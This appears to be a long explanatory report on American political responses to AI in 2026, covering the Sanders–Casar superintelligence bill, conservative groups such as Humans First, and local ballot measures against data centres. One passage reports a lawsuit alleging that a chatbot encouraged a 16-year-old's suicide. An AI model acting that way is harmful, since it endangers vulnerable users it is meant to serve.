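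Some of its supporters work for the companies it would restrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most probably end in an existential catastrophe. These well-paid employees are unusual allies for Sanders in a campaign against Big Tech, and they may share few of his views beyond the danger of AI.

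Others who worry about superintelligence were more cautious about the proposal. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the subject seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". ITIF, a technology policy think tank, rejected the idea outright (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs, and says the bill would not pause all AI. Castro's objection still applies to the pause, because a laboratory that wanted a much larger model for biology would have to wait for the new department.

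### Whether extinction warnings are industry hype

Many people on the left who distrust AI companies also distrust warnings that AI could kill everyone. *Understanding AI* describes opponents of AI who dismiss such warnings as part of an industry hype campaign. On this view, a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and a government focused on hypothetical systems may neglect people harmed by existing software.

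This argument predates the Sanders bills. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on imagined future minds. They wanted regulation to address what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power.

Sanders is exposed to this criticism because he relies heavily on executives' claims. His March bill treats Suleyman's forecast about white-collar work as a warning, but a sceptic would treat it as a sales pitch. Sanders trusts the companies' leaders on how powerful AI will become and on almost nothing else. When reporters asked about alarmism in September, he said he would rather be called an alarmist than a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel". His answer explains his attitude to risk but gives a sceptic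 no new reason to think the risk is real.

A better reply to the hype theory is that the July break-in at Hugging Face happened, whatever OpenAI hoped to sell. It is also hard to see how employees would help market their company by endorsing a bill that could dissolve it. The theory fits an executive who warns of danger while raising money better than a researcher who asks Congress to stop the work. But Cerón Uribe and Scholz could be sincere and still overestimate the danger.

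In October Sanders tried to join the two positions in an essay for *The Atlantic*, summarised in *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian broadcaster Інше ТВ. He argued that the richest men in Silicon Valley believe in transhumanism, the once-marginal idea that technology should carry people beyond human nature. As evidence he quoted a 2017 remark by Sam Altman that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants, and a recent post in which Musk compared humanity to the small program that starts up a computer. On this argument, oligarchs are willing to risk human extinction, or even want it, so a voter who cares only about the oligarchs' power has a reason to care about superintelligence.

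This is clever politics, but the evidence is too weak for the conclusion. Speculative remarks by a few men do not establish a shared plan, and an AI company with no interest in transhumanism could lose control of a system just as easily. Sanders also wrote that 73% of Americans fear AI could threaten humanity's survival. In the ABC News poll the same month, only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Both figures can be true, since people can think something is possible without thinking it likely.

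The dispute has practical effects. In a North Carolina congressional primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a super PAC led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson backed the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who won narrowly. The distrust is mutual. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears human extinction from AI, went to a British protest in February and complained that its mood was a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing".

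### Owning the companies

Another group on the left, which also includes Sanders, wants the public to share in the earnings from AI. In June 2026 he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would levy a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their stock. The government would hold the shares in a fund that Sanders values at $7 trillion and that could pay each American more than $1,000 a year, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026).

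The reasoning is that if machines do more of the work, more income goes to their owners, and workers who own nothing lose out however well their unions bargain. The payments look arithmetically possible, since $1,000 for each of about 340 million people comes to roughly 5% of $7 trillion, but they would depend on the companies keeping their value. Critics told Beecher Local that the tax would put American firms at a disadvantage and drive them overseas, and one analyst called it "nutty".

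The fund also fits poorly with the September bill. If the government owned half of OpenAI, every citizen's payment would depend partly on OpenAI's growth, so a department that used its power to pause or dissolve the company would cut those payments. Public ownership can change who profits from a dangerous system without making it easier to control. The fund may reasonably be the better choice for someone whose main worry is inequality, but anyone who expects extinction should probably prefer the ban.

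### Standards without a halt

Moderate Democrats think both ideas go too far. In July 2025, before the break-in, the centrist think tank Third Way argued in the agenda Jones described that Democrats were too pessimistic about AI and should offer federal land for data centres. Moderates have since put more weight on safety. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the government's standards institute to publish guidance on deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams pointed out that the guidance would be voluntary.

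Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and the Republican Jay Obernolte have drafted a stronger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would provide for independent bodies to verify frontier developers' work and make the Commerce Department's AI standards centre permanent in law, according to a summary from Trahan's office. Companies could keep training new models in the meantime.

The case for these bills is that they have Republican co-authors and would preserve the benefits of AI. Progressives reply that weak rules may be worse than a fight, because Congress could pass them and consider the matter closed. Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". A food truck needs a permit before it opens, and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would not require AI companies to get one. Trahan's draft is harder to dismiss on these grounds, but Leicht makes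 clear that it would mean losing many state laws.

### Plans from possible presidential candidates

Within 24 hours of Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September, at least 22 elected leaders, most of them Democrats, had responded by calling for regulation, according to The Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wanted rules that would let research continue "in a way that doesn't destroy us". Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois published an agenda and called for immediate action from the industry and Washington.

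Several others have made more specific proposals. The table draws on that survey, on Boston 25 News' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* and on NBC Palm Springs' *Democrats Begin Shaping AI Policies Ahead of 2028 Presidential Race* (2026).

| Possible candidate | Main proposals | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom, governor of California | Faster introduction of independent oversight and "kill switches" that let developers shut down their systems | Boston 25 News |
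| Josh Shapiro, governor of Pennsylvania | Federal standards, outside oversight and tighter limits on data centres | Boston 25 News, NBC Palm Springs |
| Wes Moore, governor of Maryland | Protection for workers and for people's likenesses, with humans kept in control | NBC Palm Springs |
| Ro Khanna, representative from California | A federal agency, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models | The Big Picture |
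| Mark Kelly, senator from Arizona | A tax on leading AI companies to fund training and unemployment benefits | NBC Palm Springs |
| Ruben Gallego, senator from Arizona | Public service jobs for displaced workers, paid for by taxes on the technology industry | NBC Palm Springs |

None of these proposals includes a permanent ban on superintelligence. Khanna's is closest to the Sanders–Casar bill, since it would also require approval before release and make some violations a crime. Kelly and Gallego have adopted the argument for redistribution but not the proposal for public ownership. Shapiro has said that responsible policy could require slowing advanced AI until developers can establish that it is safe. Many voters accept that condition, but he has not said who would decide whether it had been met.

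Newsom has moved furthest from his earlier position. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. A state advisory committee has now recommended giving California officials authority to limit the development of systems that could cause a catastrophe. If Newsom or his successor adopts that recommendation, California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, could slow both companies down without waiting for Congress, unless federal law overrides it first.

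## American conservatives who oppose their party's AI policy

Republicans first split openly over AI in the summer of 2025, when Congress nearly stopped states from regulating it. The House passed Donald Trump's main budget bill, which included a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the freeze was there. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the revolt that followed. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other governors. They endorsed "American AI dominance" but refused to give up their states' power to protect citizens. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and other Republican senators also opposed the freeze. Ted Cruz, who backed it, offered his colleague Marsha Blackburn a five-year version with some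 exemptions, but the deal collapsed after Steve Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office.

The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. That margin exaggerates the strength of the revolt, because senators already knew the freeze could not pass and its supporters had little to gain by defending it. By November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to revive the proposal by attaching it to the annual defence bill with Trump's support, according to The Blaze's *Big Tech's AI boom hits voters hard*. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described Republicans as openly split over what to do.

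### Bannon and the tech oligarchs

Bannon, who hosts the *War Room* podcast, objects mainly to who holds power, and warns of "technofeudalism", in which rich technology owners use AI to control ordinary Americans. He also expects severe job losses. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* quotes him calling AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind". In January 2026 he said working-class people were angry because nobody had been open with or accountable to them about how AI was arriving, according to the Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*.

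Bannon's opponents include some of Trump's allies, such as Elon Musk and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks. Blaze Media objects that populists lump together men who feud with each other, and says that Andreessen and Peter Thiel see themselves as enemies of Big Tech. But Bannon's argument does not require these men to conspire, since a few rich men who dislike each other can still make decisions that nobody else had a say in. His claim that data centres drain aquifers is weaker. Blaze Media puts their share of American freshwater consumption at about 0.2%, although the share could be higher in a dry county.

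### Joe Allen and the religious case

Joe Allen set up lighting and sound for concerts until the pandemic, then started writing about technology and became a regular on Bannon's podcast. His book, *Dark Aeon*, attacks transhumanism. He told Woolf that building AI was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. In his view, developers first make an image of the human mind and then try to make something greater, which amounts to making a god.

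In March 2026 Allen took this argument to First Baptist Church in Dallas, whose leader is a longtime ally of Trump. Hadas Gold reported in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular* that he told several hundred parishioners the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a "religion of AI". One slide showed the faces of AI executives on the tentacles of a monster from H.P. Lovecraft. Allen says he accepts modern technology as a tool but objects to treating AI as an authority on what is good and true. Elizabeth Gomez Crocker, who described herself to Gold as a "Trumpy", feared that AI would replace jobs and wanted development to slow down so that people could do more research.

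Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI traces evangelical unease to the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Safety tests cannot resolve that objection, because a model that could not help anyone build a weapon might still be an attempt to surpass humanity. The religious argument therefore supports a ban on superintelligence better than it supports testing. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Allen has never been convinced that AI will bring collective ruin, though he thought such warnings were compelling enough to build a movement on.

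Other religious conservatives want much less. A group of Christian ministers told the White House in May 2025 that they wanted to see the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly", not slowing down. The American Conservative reports that many conservative sceptics also welcomed *Magnifica humanitas*, the Pope's encyclical on the dangers of AI. Bernie Sanders attacks transhumanism too, though he fears extinction rather than the idolatry that worries Allen.

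### DeSantis, Hawley and the pro-family groups

Florida governor Ron DeSantis has adopted Allen's vocabulary. In January, *Here Comes the AI Backlash* (Caldwell, 2026) reported that he had urged his followers to reject the "transhumanist" strain in AI "with every fiber of our being". His main proposal, the Florida AI Bill of Rights, would require children to get a parent's permission before opening an account with a chatbot companion. He was still pursuing it in March, three months after Trump's order against state AI laws, so the bill also tested whether a Republican state would legislate against the president's wishes.

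The Florida senate passed the bill, but the speaker of the state House, Daniel Perez, refused to hold a vote on it. Spitfire News objects that laws of this kind would probably force adults to give identity documents to private companies to prove their age, which is a problem for people who fear surveillance by Big Tech. Allen dismissed that objection when the site raised it with him. Defending state powers also protects California's AI laws as well as Florida's, which some conservatives may dislike.

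Hawley, a senator from Missouri, was among the first to call for scrapping the 2025 freeze and has since made opposition to AI a growing part of his political identity. He speaks for Republicans who worry about workers and children, but their proposals for workers are much less developed. Memories of the factory closures of the 1980s to the 2000s explain the fear of automation, yet The American Conservative finds that the sceptics' proposals on jobs are often vague because the subject is uncomfortable for Republicans. A serious attempt to protect workers might need new taxes or limits on employers.

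Protections for children are relatively easy to write into law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher and school counsellor, opposed the proposed federal freeze on state AI laws because it would have undone a child-protection law that Texas had just passed. In September 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine testified to Congress about their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had killed himself. They are suing OpenAI because they say its chatbot encouraged him.

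Pro-family groups extend the argument to marriage and the home. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, became active after he heard that an AI companion had nearly destroyed a friend's marriage. He has since spoken at other churches and helped write material about AI for religious leaders, and he asks for "common-sense regulation". Brad Littlejohn, who advises the socially conservative Alliance for a Better Future, argues that AI is already harming children, workers and communities. These concerns do not necessarily lead to rules for frontier models, but some pro-family conservatives do want such rules. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed a Humans First letter asking for them in May 2026.

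### How Humans First began

Humans First started as a joint project of left and right. Allen was using the phrase "humans first" for his own views by May 2025. That year he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that researches and lobbies on the dangers of AI. Allen says they began discussing a new group that summer. In January 2026 Zhang and a CAIS colleague incorporated what became Humans First, and CAIS lent it money to start. People at CAIS had also asked Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser, who could lead the conservative half, and he recommended Amy Kremer.

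Kremer had helped found the Tea Party, the right-wing protest movement of 2009, and had run several pro-Trump groups. She also helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she did not take part in the attack. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left-wing half of Humans First.

The group went public in March with a series of town halls. At one in a Manhattan church, more than fifty people heard three speakers, all with backgrounds in left-wing organising, while Allen sat at the back. The organisers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their large investors. The list included Anthropic, although it is the company most closely associated with AI safety.

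The arrangement lasted about a month. In April Humans First announced that it would work only with conservatives, with Kremer as its chair, and that its progressive staff would form a separate organisation. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the original plan was "a great idea" in theory but that left and right used different words and worked in different ways. She told Transformer that activists also need to trust one another, which is hard when they disagree about Trump. Transformer suggests another motive. Critics with access to Trump were already calling the group a left-wing front, and a purely conservative organisation might be easier to defend. Both motives may have played a part. Allen, who wanted to stay outside both parties, left because of the split.

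Kremer's new team came largely from Trump's movement. Chris Barron, who handles its communications, spoke for the Trump campaign in 2016, and another adviser, Sarah Makin, worked in the first Trump administration. Kremer wrote in an April opinion article for The Washington Times (2026) that technology billionaires were trying to take over the MAGA movement, as wealthy interests had once tried to take over the Tea Party, and her critics made much the same accusation against her.

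### The letter from Trump's allies

In mid-May more than 60 Trump supporters signed the group's letter asking the president for an executive order that would require the government to test and approve "potentially dangerous" frontier systems before companies deploy them. About three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser also signed, as did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute.

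The signatories compared frontier AI to nuclear materials, which the government strictly controls, and to aircraft, which it certifies. They worried about systems that could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They also presented approval as an "America First" policy and accused "unelected elites" of experimenting on the public.

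The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Musk's xAI and other companies had already agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for national security reviews. The dispute was therefore about whether officials could refuse permission to release a model. Even administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from that power, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

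Trump did not grant the request. On 21 May, within a week of receiving the letter, he backed off an executive order on AI, and Fortune (2026) credited technology billionaires with persuading him. Fortune also reported a Future of Life Institute poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The poll suggests that the signatories' views were close to those of the party's voters on testing, though not necessarily on approval.

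### The protests of 18 July

Humans First then turned to data centres. In June it had 13 locations for a day of protest aimed particularly at conservatives, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). By the day of the protest, that had grown to 142 in 42 states, including 18 in Texas and 11 in Georgia, according to Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026).

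Many of the protests were small. About a dozen people each attended in Atlanta and Tyler, Texas, and around 50 turned out in the heat of California's Imperial County. Steidler, in *On the Ground at the "National" Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, counted at most 15 in Charles Town, West Virginia. He favours data centres, but his figure is in line with those from Reuters. Transformer reported that more than 30 people marched through rain and wildfire smoke in New Jersey. Barron said Humans First had no national count. If every protest had drawn between 12 and 50 people, the total would have been roughly 1,700 to 7,100, but this range is only a rough guide because the protests with reported counts were not chosen at random.

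Five days later, Schmad (2026) reported for Fox News Digital that the organisers of the protests included Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists. Fox's summary, reprinted in Instapundit's *ASTROTURF ALL THE WAY DOWN* (2026), lists an Illinois Green Party chapter that wants to impeach Trump, a Georgia group founded to resist Trump's agenda, and a featured speaker from the Party for Socialism and Liberation. Fox also examined footage of five protests and found sparse crowds. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) took these findings as proof that the group's claim to be conservative was "a lie".

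On the day of the protests, Barron defended the turnout, saying Humans First was "thrilled" with it, and Kremer called anger at data centres nonpartisan. In August, Kremer responded to the broader accusation that the group was a front by saying she would compare her "conservative credentials" with anyone's.

According to Transformer, Humans First advertised the day on social media and invited local groups to sign up, which is a simpler explanation for the Green organisers' involvement than a hidden network. In New Jersey, the protesters who spoke to Transformer included Democrats and Republicans, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the march there, learned only that day about Kremer's role in the 6 January rally. Humans First had conservative leaders but politically mixed local partners, so it was misleading to call the day a conservative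 uprising.

Kremer also disagreed with the New Jersey marchers, who wanted to stop data centre development immediately. Kremer opposes moratoriums on approving data centres. A preview version of Humans First's protest site, *Big Tech is building in your backyard*, calls the group "pro-innovation" and lists seven risks of AI, beginning with mass surveillance and ending with existential risk.

### Who is behind it

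Kremer told Transformer in the summer that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan from CAIS, and declined to say how large it was. By early 2024, CAIS had received more than $10.5 million from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which is backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer disclosed in its article.

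Kremer says that Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not given to CAIS for several years, and that the group was already independent when she joined. It is unclear whether the group has other large funders.

Critics go well beyond these facts. The Dossier, a newsletter by Jordan Schachtel, argues that effective altruists still run Humans First and have hired a conservative to promote their programme. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, which supports Trump's AI agenda, so he has an interest in the dispute too. His main evidence is the group's turn to conservatives in April. He argues that a real movement could not change its politics so suddenly without a revolt among its members. But Allen, whose ideas gave the group its name, did leave over that change.

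The loan may still give CAIS influence, and the two organisations both want frontier AI regulated. But this does not show that CAIS chooses Kremer's positions, or that conservative opposition to AI is manufactured. Schachtel conceded part of this in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, writing that the group's founders had "harvested" the views of people such as Bannon, not created them. The evidence supports the charge that Humans First did not begin as a spontaneous conservative movement, but it is much weaker on who controls the group now.

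### The Republican case for the industry

Republicans who support the industry expect AI to cure diseases, make energy cheap and speed up economic growth. Dean Ball, a former Trump official who now works at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that America's future felt "genuinely exciting" for the first time in a long while. The White House argues that AI will create many jobs, and that different rules in every state would hold companies back. Supporters also say delay could let China win. Kremer replies that some of them want to sell China the chips it needs, which is a fair criticism of Sacks but not of the pro-AI conservatives who oppose those sales.

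Conservatives who support the party's AI policy dispute populists' claim to speak for "America First". The America First Policy Institute (2025) announced a $10 million programme called "Winning the AI Race", with an agenda it describes as centred on American workers and values.

Schachtel also appeals to conservatives who distrust regulators. He expects institutions with almost no conservatives to write and enforce any safety standards, and to cite "harm" as grounds for censoring opinions. The May letter concerned weapons, infrastructure and financial markets, not political speech. Still, a government that can refuse to license a model can put strong pressure on its maker, and a future Democratic president would inherit that power.

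### How far officeholders have moved

The dissidents have been better at blocking measures than at passing them. They helped defeat the 2025 freeze, but DeSantis could not get his bill through a legislature his own party controlled, and Trump did not order the approval system that Bannon and Kremer wanted. The American Conservative judged in August 2026 that the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans belonged to neither camp. These Republicans are generally pro-business, often know little about AI policy and usually side with the industry.

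These Republicans make minor concessions. Many say that data centres should pay more for their electricity and that communities should have a say, but don't support tighter limits on construction. Trump has also said that technology companies must pay the full cost of the energy their data centres need.

The administration has shown signs of shifting its position. Sacks gave up his post as Trump's AI adviser for a looser role, and Sriram Krishnan, another industry ally, left. Officials also placed export controls on models they considered dangerous. The populists may have contributed, but Axios had reported in May that the White House was considering more regulation because the models were becoming so powerful.

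Elections could give Republicans a stronger reason to change their AI policy. The Blaze warned them after the 2025 elections that Democrats were winning on the issue. In Georgia, the Democrat Peter Hubbard beat a Republican member of the state's utility commission by 26 points after attacking favourable deals for data centres. Hubbard said the cost of living had mattered most, with data centres a close second.

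Kremer and Bannon have mostly tried to persuade Trump rather than threaten him. The May letter praised his "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership", and Kremer says she knows he "can be moved on issues". In October, Humans First published an "America First" platform that proposes export controls and visa restrictions (Ashley Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

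## Local opposition to data centres

Many towns already had a group fighting a data centre, which is probably why Humans First found partners for its July protests in so many places. Data Center Opposition Report, a website that tracks these groups, counts at least 268 in 37 states and says they organise more than 300,000 people, according to Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026).

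Data centres are easier to organise against than AI models. A company can train a model on rented chips without telling anyone, and outsiders have no formal chance to object. But a data centre has a known location and usually needs a permit or zoning change from locally elected officials, who normally have to hold a public hearing first. Neighbours will see and hear the building, and may pay for it through their electricity bills. To stop it, they need to persuade a few councillors rather than Congress.

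Data centres are also among the few parts of AI that people can see. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, that data centres represent both voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI and the rising price of energy. Polls suggest that the building itself matters more to voters than what it represents. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. In April, Change Research (2026) asked about data centres with and without saying that they power AI. National opposition was 55% with the mention of AI and 51% without it, but the mention made minimal difference when the question was about a local site.

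### From proposal to ballot

Developers usually start by looking for land, electricity and tax breaks, often in private. HPPR's *Data center backlash set to sway midterm elections* (2026) reports that activists complain about local officials signing non-disclosure agreements with technology companies. In Jay, Maine, even local officials learned of a planned data centre from a newspaper, according to O'Connor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*. Secrecy can save a company time, but residents who find out late are angry about the secrecy as well as the data centre.

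The next step is often a request to rezone the land, which opponents can contest at a public meeting. In June 2026 Smartland Energy proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant outside Upper Sandusky, Ohio, a city of fewer than 7,000 people. It planned to sell the power to a data centre on the adjacent land. Angela Huffman, a farmer who also runs a national group opposed to corporate concentration in agriculture, said organisers did not have to explain the issue to anyone because people already knew about data centres and were worried about them (Evans, 2026, *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot*).

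Smartland withdrew its zoning request after residents filled the meetings, but Huffman's group wanted a lasting ban. Lawyers from Conserve Ohio, a statewide campaign, drafted an amendment to the city charter. The organisers submitted 301 signatures. Officials accepted 192, and the organisers then learned that they needed 212. They went out again hours before the deadline and finished with 229, according to Huffman's account in Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Nearly 77% of voters approved the amendment in November.

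When a council approves a data centre despite local opposition, residents can try to reverse the decision or remove the people who made it. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that commissioners in Piqua, Ohio, used an emergency vote to approve a $1 billion data centre for Meta without the usual three readings. A year later, voters recalled three of the commissioners, including the mayor. In Festus, Missouri, voters replaced half of their eight-member council in April during a similar dispute, according to WBUR (2026).

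Opponents and developers also use the courts. In Ottawa, Kansas, residents collected enough signatures for a ban, but the city commission did not act. Two of them sued, and in October a judge ordered a vote, according to O'Shea Becker's *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*. In Urbana, Ohio, the developer sued. Thor Equities says a local moratorium and new zoning rules blocked its project after it had submitted a plan. It has offered the city $50 million to settle, and WYSO reports that Urbana could owe more than $100 million if it loses in court. That risk gives small cities a strong reason to write their rules before a developer applies. More than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centres by August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

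### Vineland, New Jersey

The Vineland data centre stands among farms in southern New Jersey, near homes and two schools. DataOne is building it for Nebius, which rents out computing power, and Microsoft will use the capacity under a deal worth at least $17 billion. Construction began in early 2025. The site will use up to 350 megawatts, more than double what Vineland uses now, according to *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility* (Hayes, 2026).

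Residents objected to the noise, the air pollution and how officials had handled the zoning. Hundreds of people came to council and planning meetings, and a local group called SustainSJ led the campaign. Neighbours sued DataOne in federal court over the noise, and the county health department cited the company for it.

The most serious complaint began when a farmer noticed unidentified equipment in satellite images of the site. Zac Landicini, a founder of SustainSJ, raised it at a city council meeting in February 2026, according to Infobae's *Un centro de datos recibe multa de 1,1 millones de dólares* (2026). State inspectors did not visit until 29 July. They found 62 gas generators, each the size of a lorry trailer, that had not been there at their previous inspection in December. New Jersey requires a permit for any generator of 37 kilowatts or more. These were about 2,000 kilowatts each,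 and DataOne had no permits for them. Together the generators could supply about 123 megawatts, roughly a third of the site's planned demand.

In late August the news outlet Floodlight published thermal drone images of the generators. On 22 September the state fined DataOne $1.07 million, its largest penalty ever against a data centre, and ordered it to get permits or stop. Simon (2026) pointed out in *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal* that the company could keep running them for another 45 days. The fine was less than 0.01% of the value of the Microsoft deal. Ben Dziobek, a climate campaigner, told New Jersey 101.5 (*NJ high-density data center hit with $1 million fine*) that companies build first, switch the site on and pay a fine if anyone catches them.

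DataOne called the generators a temporary measure until it could install fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center fined more than $1 million*. DataOne first said it would apply for the permits, but later contested the fine, arguing that it did not need them. The New Republic reported after the November election that the generators were apparently still running and that residents found the site louder than ever.

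The local Republican congressman, Jeff Van Drew, had supported the project. One of its developers called his support "critical" to getting it started, and its investors gave money to his campaign. Van Drew later withdrew his public support, but his Democratic opponent, Zack Mullock, attacked him over the project and beat him by three points. Mullock was not sure how much the data centre had contributed to his win.

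Residents of Vineland, New Jersey, did much of the regulators' work, and the state penalised the company partly as a result. But they have not stopped the project, which already had approval and a customer when they tried to change it. Towns that act earlier can refuse data centres, and around 100 New Jersey municipalities have now banned or paused them.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

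Voters began to decide directly on data centre development in the spring. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a ballot measure that gave residents a vote on large tax-funded development districts. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) calls it the first of its kind. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

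On 3 November voters in 10 states decided 41 measures, and 40 of the results went against the industry. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) shows that all 41 were local. Other reports can easily be misread as describing statewide votes. The Conversation (2026), for example, refers to an "outright ban on data center construction in Ohio", a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a Kansas prohibition on a type of battery storage, but none of the three states held a statewide vote on data centres. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is wrong about North Dakota, where voters rejected the only measure, a proposed restriction.

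Ohio had 21 measures in 18 communities, because Wilmington voted separately on four pieces of land. Eleven were bans, most on sites above 25 megawatts. A proposed amendment to the state constitution would have set the same limit across Ohio but did not qualify for the 2026 ballot. Conserve Ohio is now collecting signatures for 2027.

Towns in Maine voted individually, mostly for 180-day pauses. The legislature had passed a statewide moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it to save the project in Jay. That project later fell through. Her elected successor, Hannah Pingree, has said she would sign a ban. The measure in Ottawa, Kansas, applies only within that city.

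The examples in this table come from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), O’Shea Becker and Budion's *Several Maine towns approve data center moratoriums on local ballots*, and Thornton and Ford's *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*.

| Place | What the measure would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton, Ohio | Ban data centres above 25 megawatts | Passed with 80% |
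| Granville, Ohio | Ban all data centres | Passed with 82% |
| Grove City, Ohio | Require a citywide vote on very large developments | Passed with 55% |
| Perry, Ohio | Make developers who seek tax breaks post a bond to back their promises on jobs and tax | Passed with 87% |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Reverse the rezoning of more than 500 acres | Passed with at least 79% on each of four votes |
| Ottawa, Kansas | Ban data centres above 25 megawatts for 10 years | Passed with 72% |
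| Wells, Maine | Pause data centres of 100,000 square feet or more for 180 days | Passed with 82% |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Slow industrial developments, including data centres | Failed, with about three-quarters against |

Counts of the measures vary. Thornton and Ford give at least 45, while *Ballot measures signal tougher local terms for data-center expansion* (Chen, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia tally for the whole year in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits. One result is disputed. O'Connor reports that 78% of voters in North Berwick, Maine, approved a permanent ban, but Budion reports that the ban failed by 1,698 votes to 738. If Budion is right, the industry may have won twice. Either way, most of the measures went in favour of restrictions. The average margin for restrictions was 49 points, and they passed in places as different as conservative Edgewater, Florida, and liberal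 Alhambra, California, according to *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026).

The number of victories is a poor measure of how much construction they prevented. Most of the Maine towns acted before anyone had proposed a data centre, and some are unlikely ever to attract one. A few Maine voters learned of the question only at the polls. In Ohio, most projects with permits will go ahead because state law often protects existing approvals. Trenton's ban, however, blocks the city's plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon site and puts in doubt a 250-megawatt project already under construction, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026).

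The industry's win in Harwood, a town of about 800 people, also involved a site under construction. The mayor and the chamber of commerce opposed the restriction, and a councillor warned that the developer might take its land, and the tax revenue, out of the city in response. On 1 December voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved bonds and tax breaks for a $6.6 billion data centre, with about 65% in favour and only around 1,000 people voting, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). Building had begun there too. People may be more willing to accept a data centre when they think it is coming anyway and the vote is about what the town gets from it, although two-thirds of voters in Piqua chose a ban when a project was already under way there.

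### Why people object

In August 2026, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 1,000 American adults about data centres in their own communities and found 65% opposed and 11% in favour. Opposition was 76% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 52% among Republicans. It crossed party lines, but Republicans were much more divided than Democrats.

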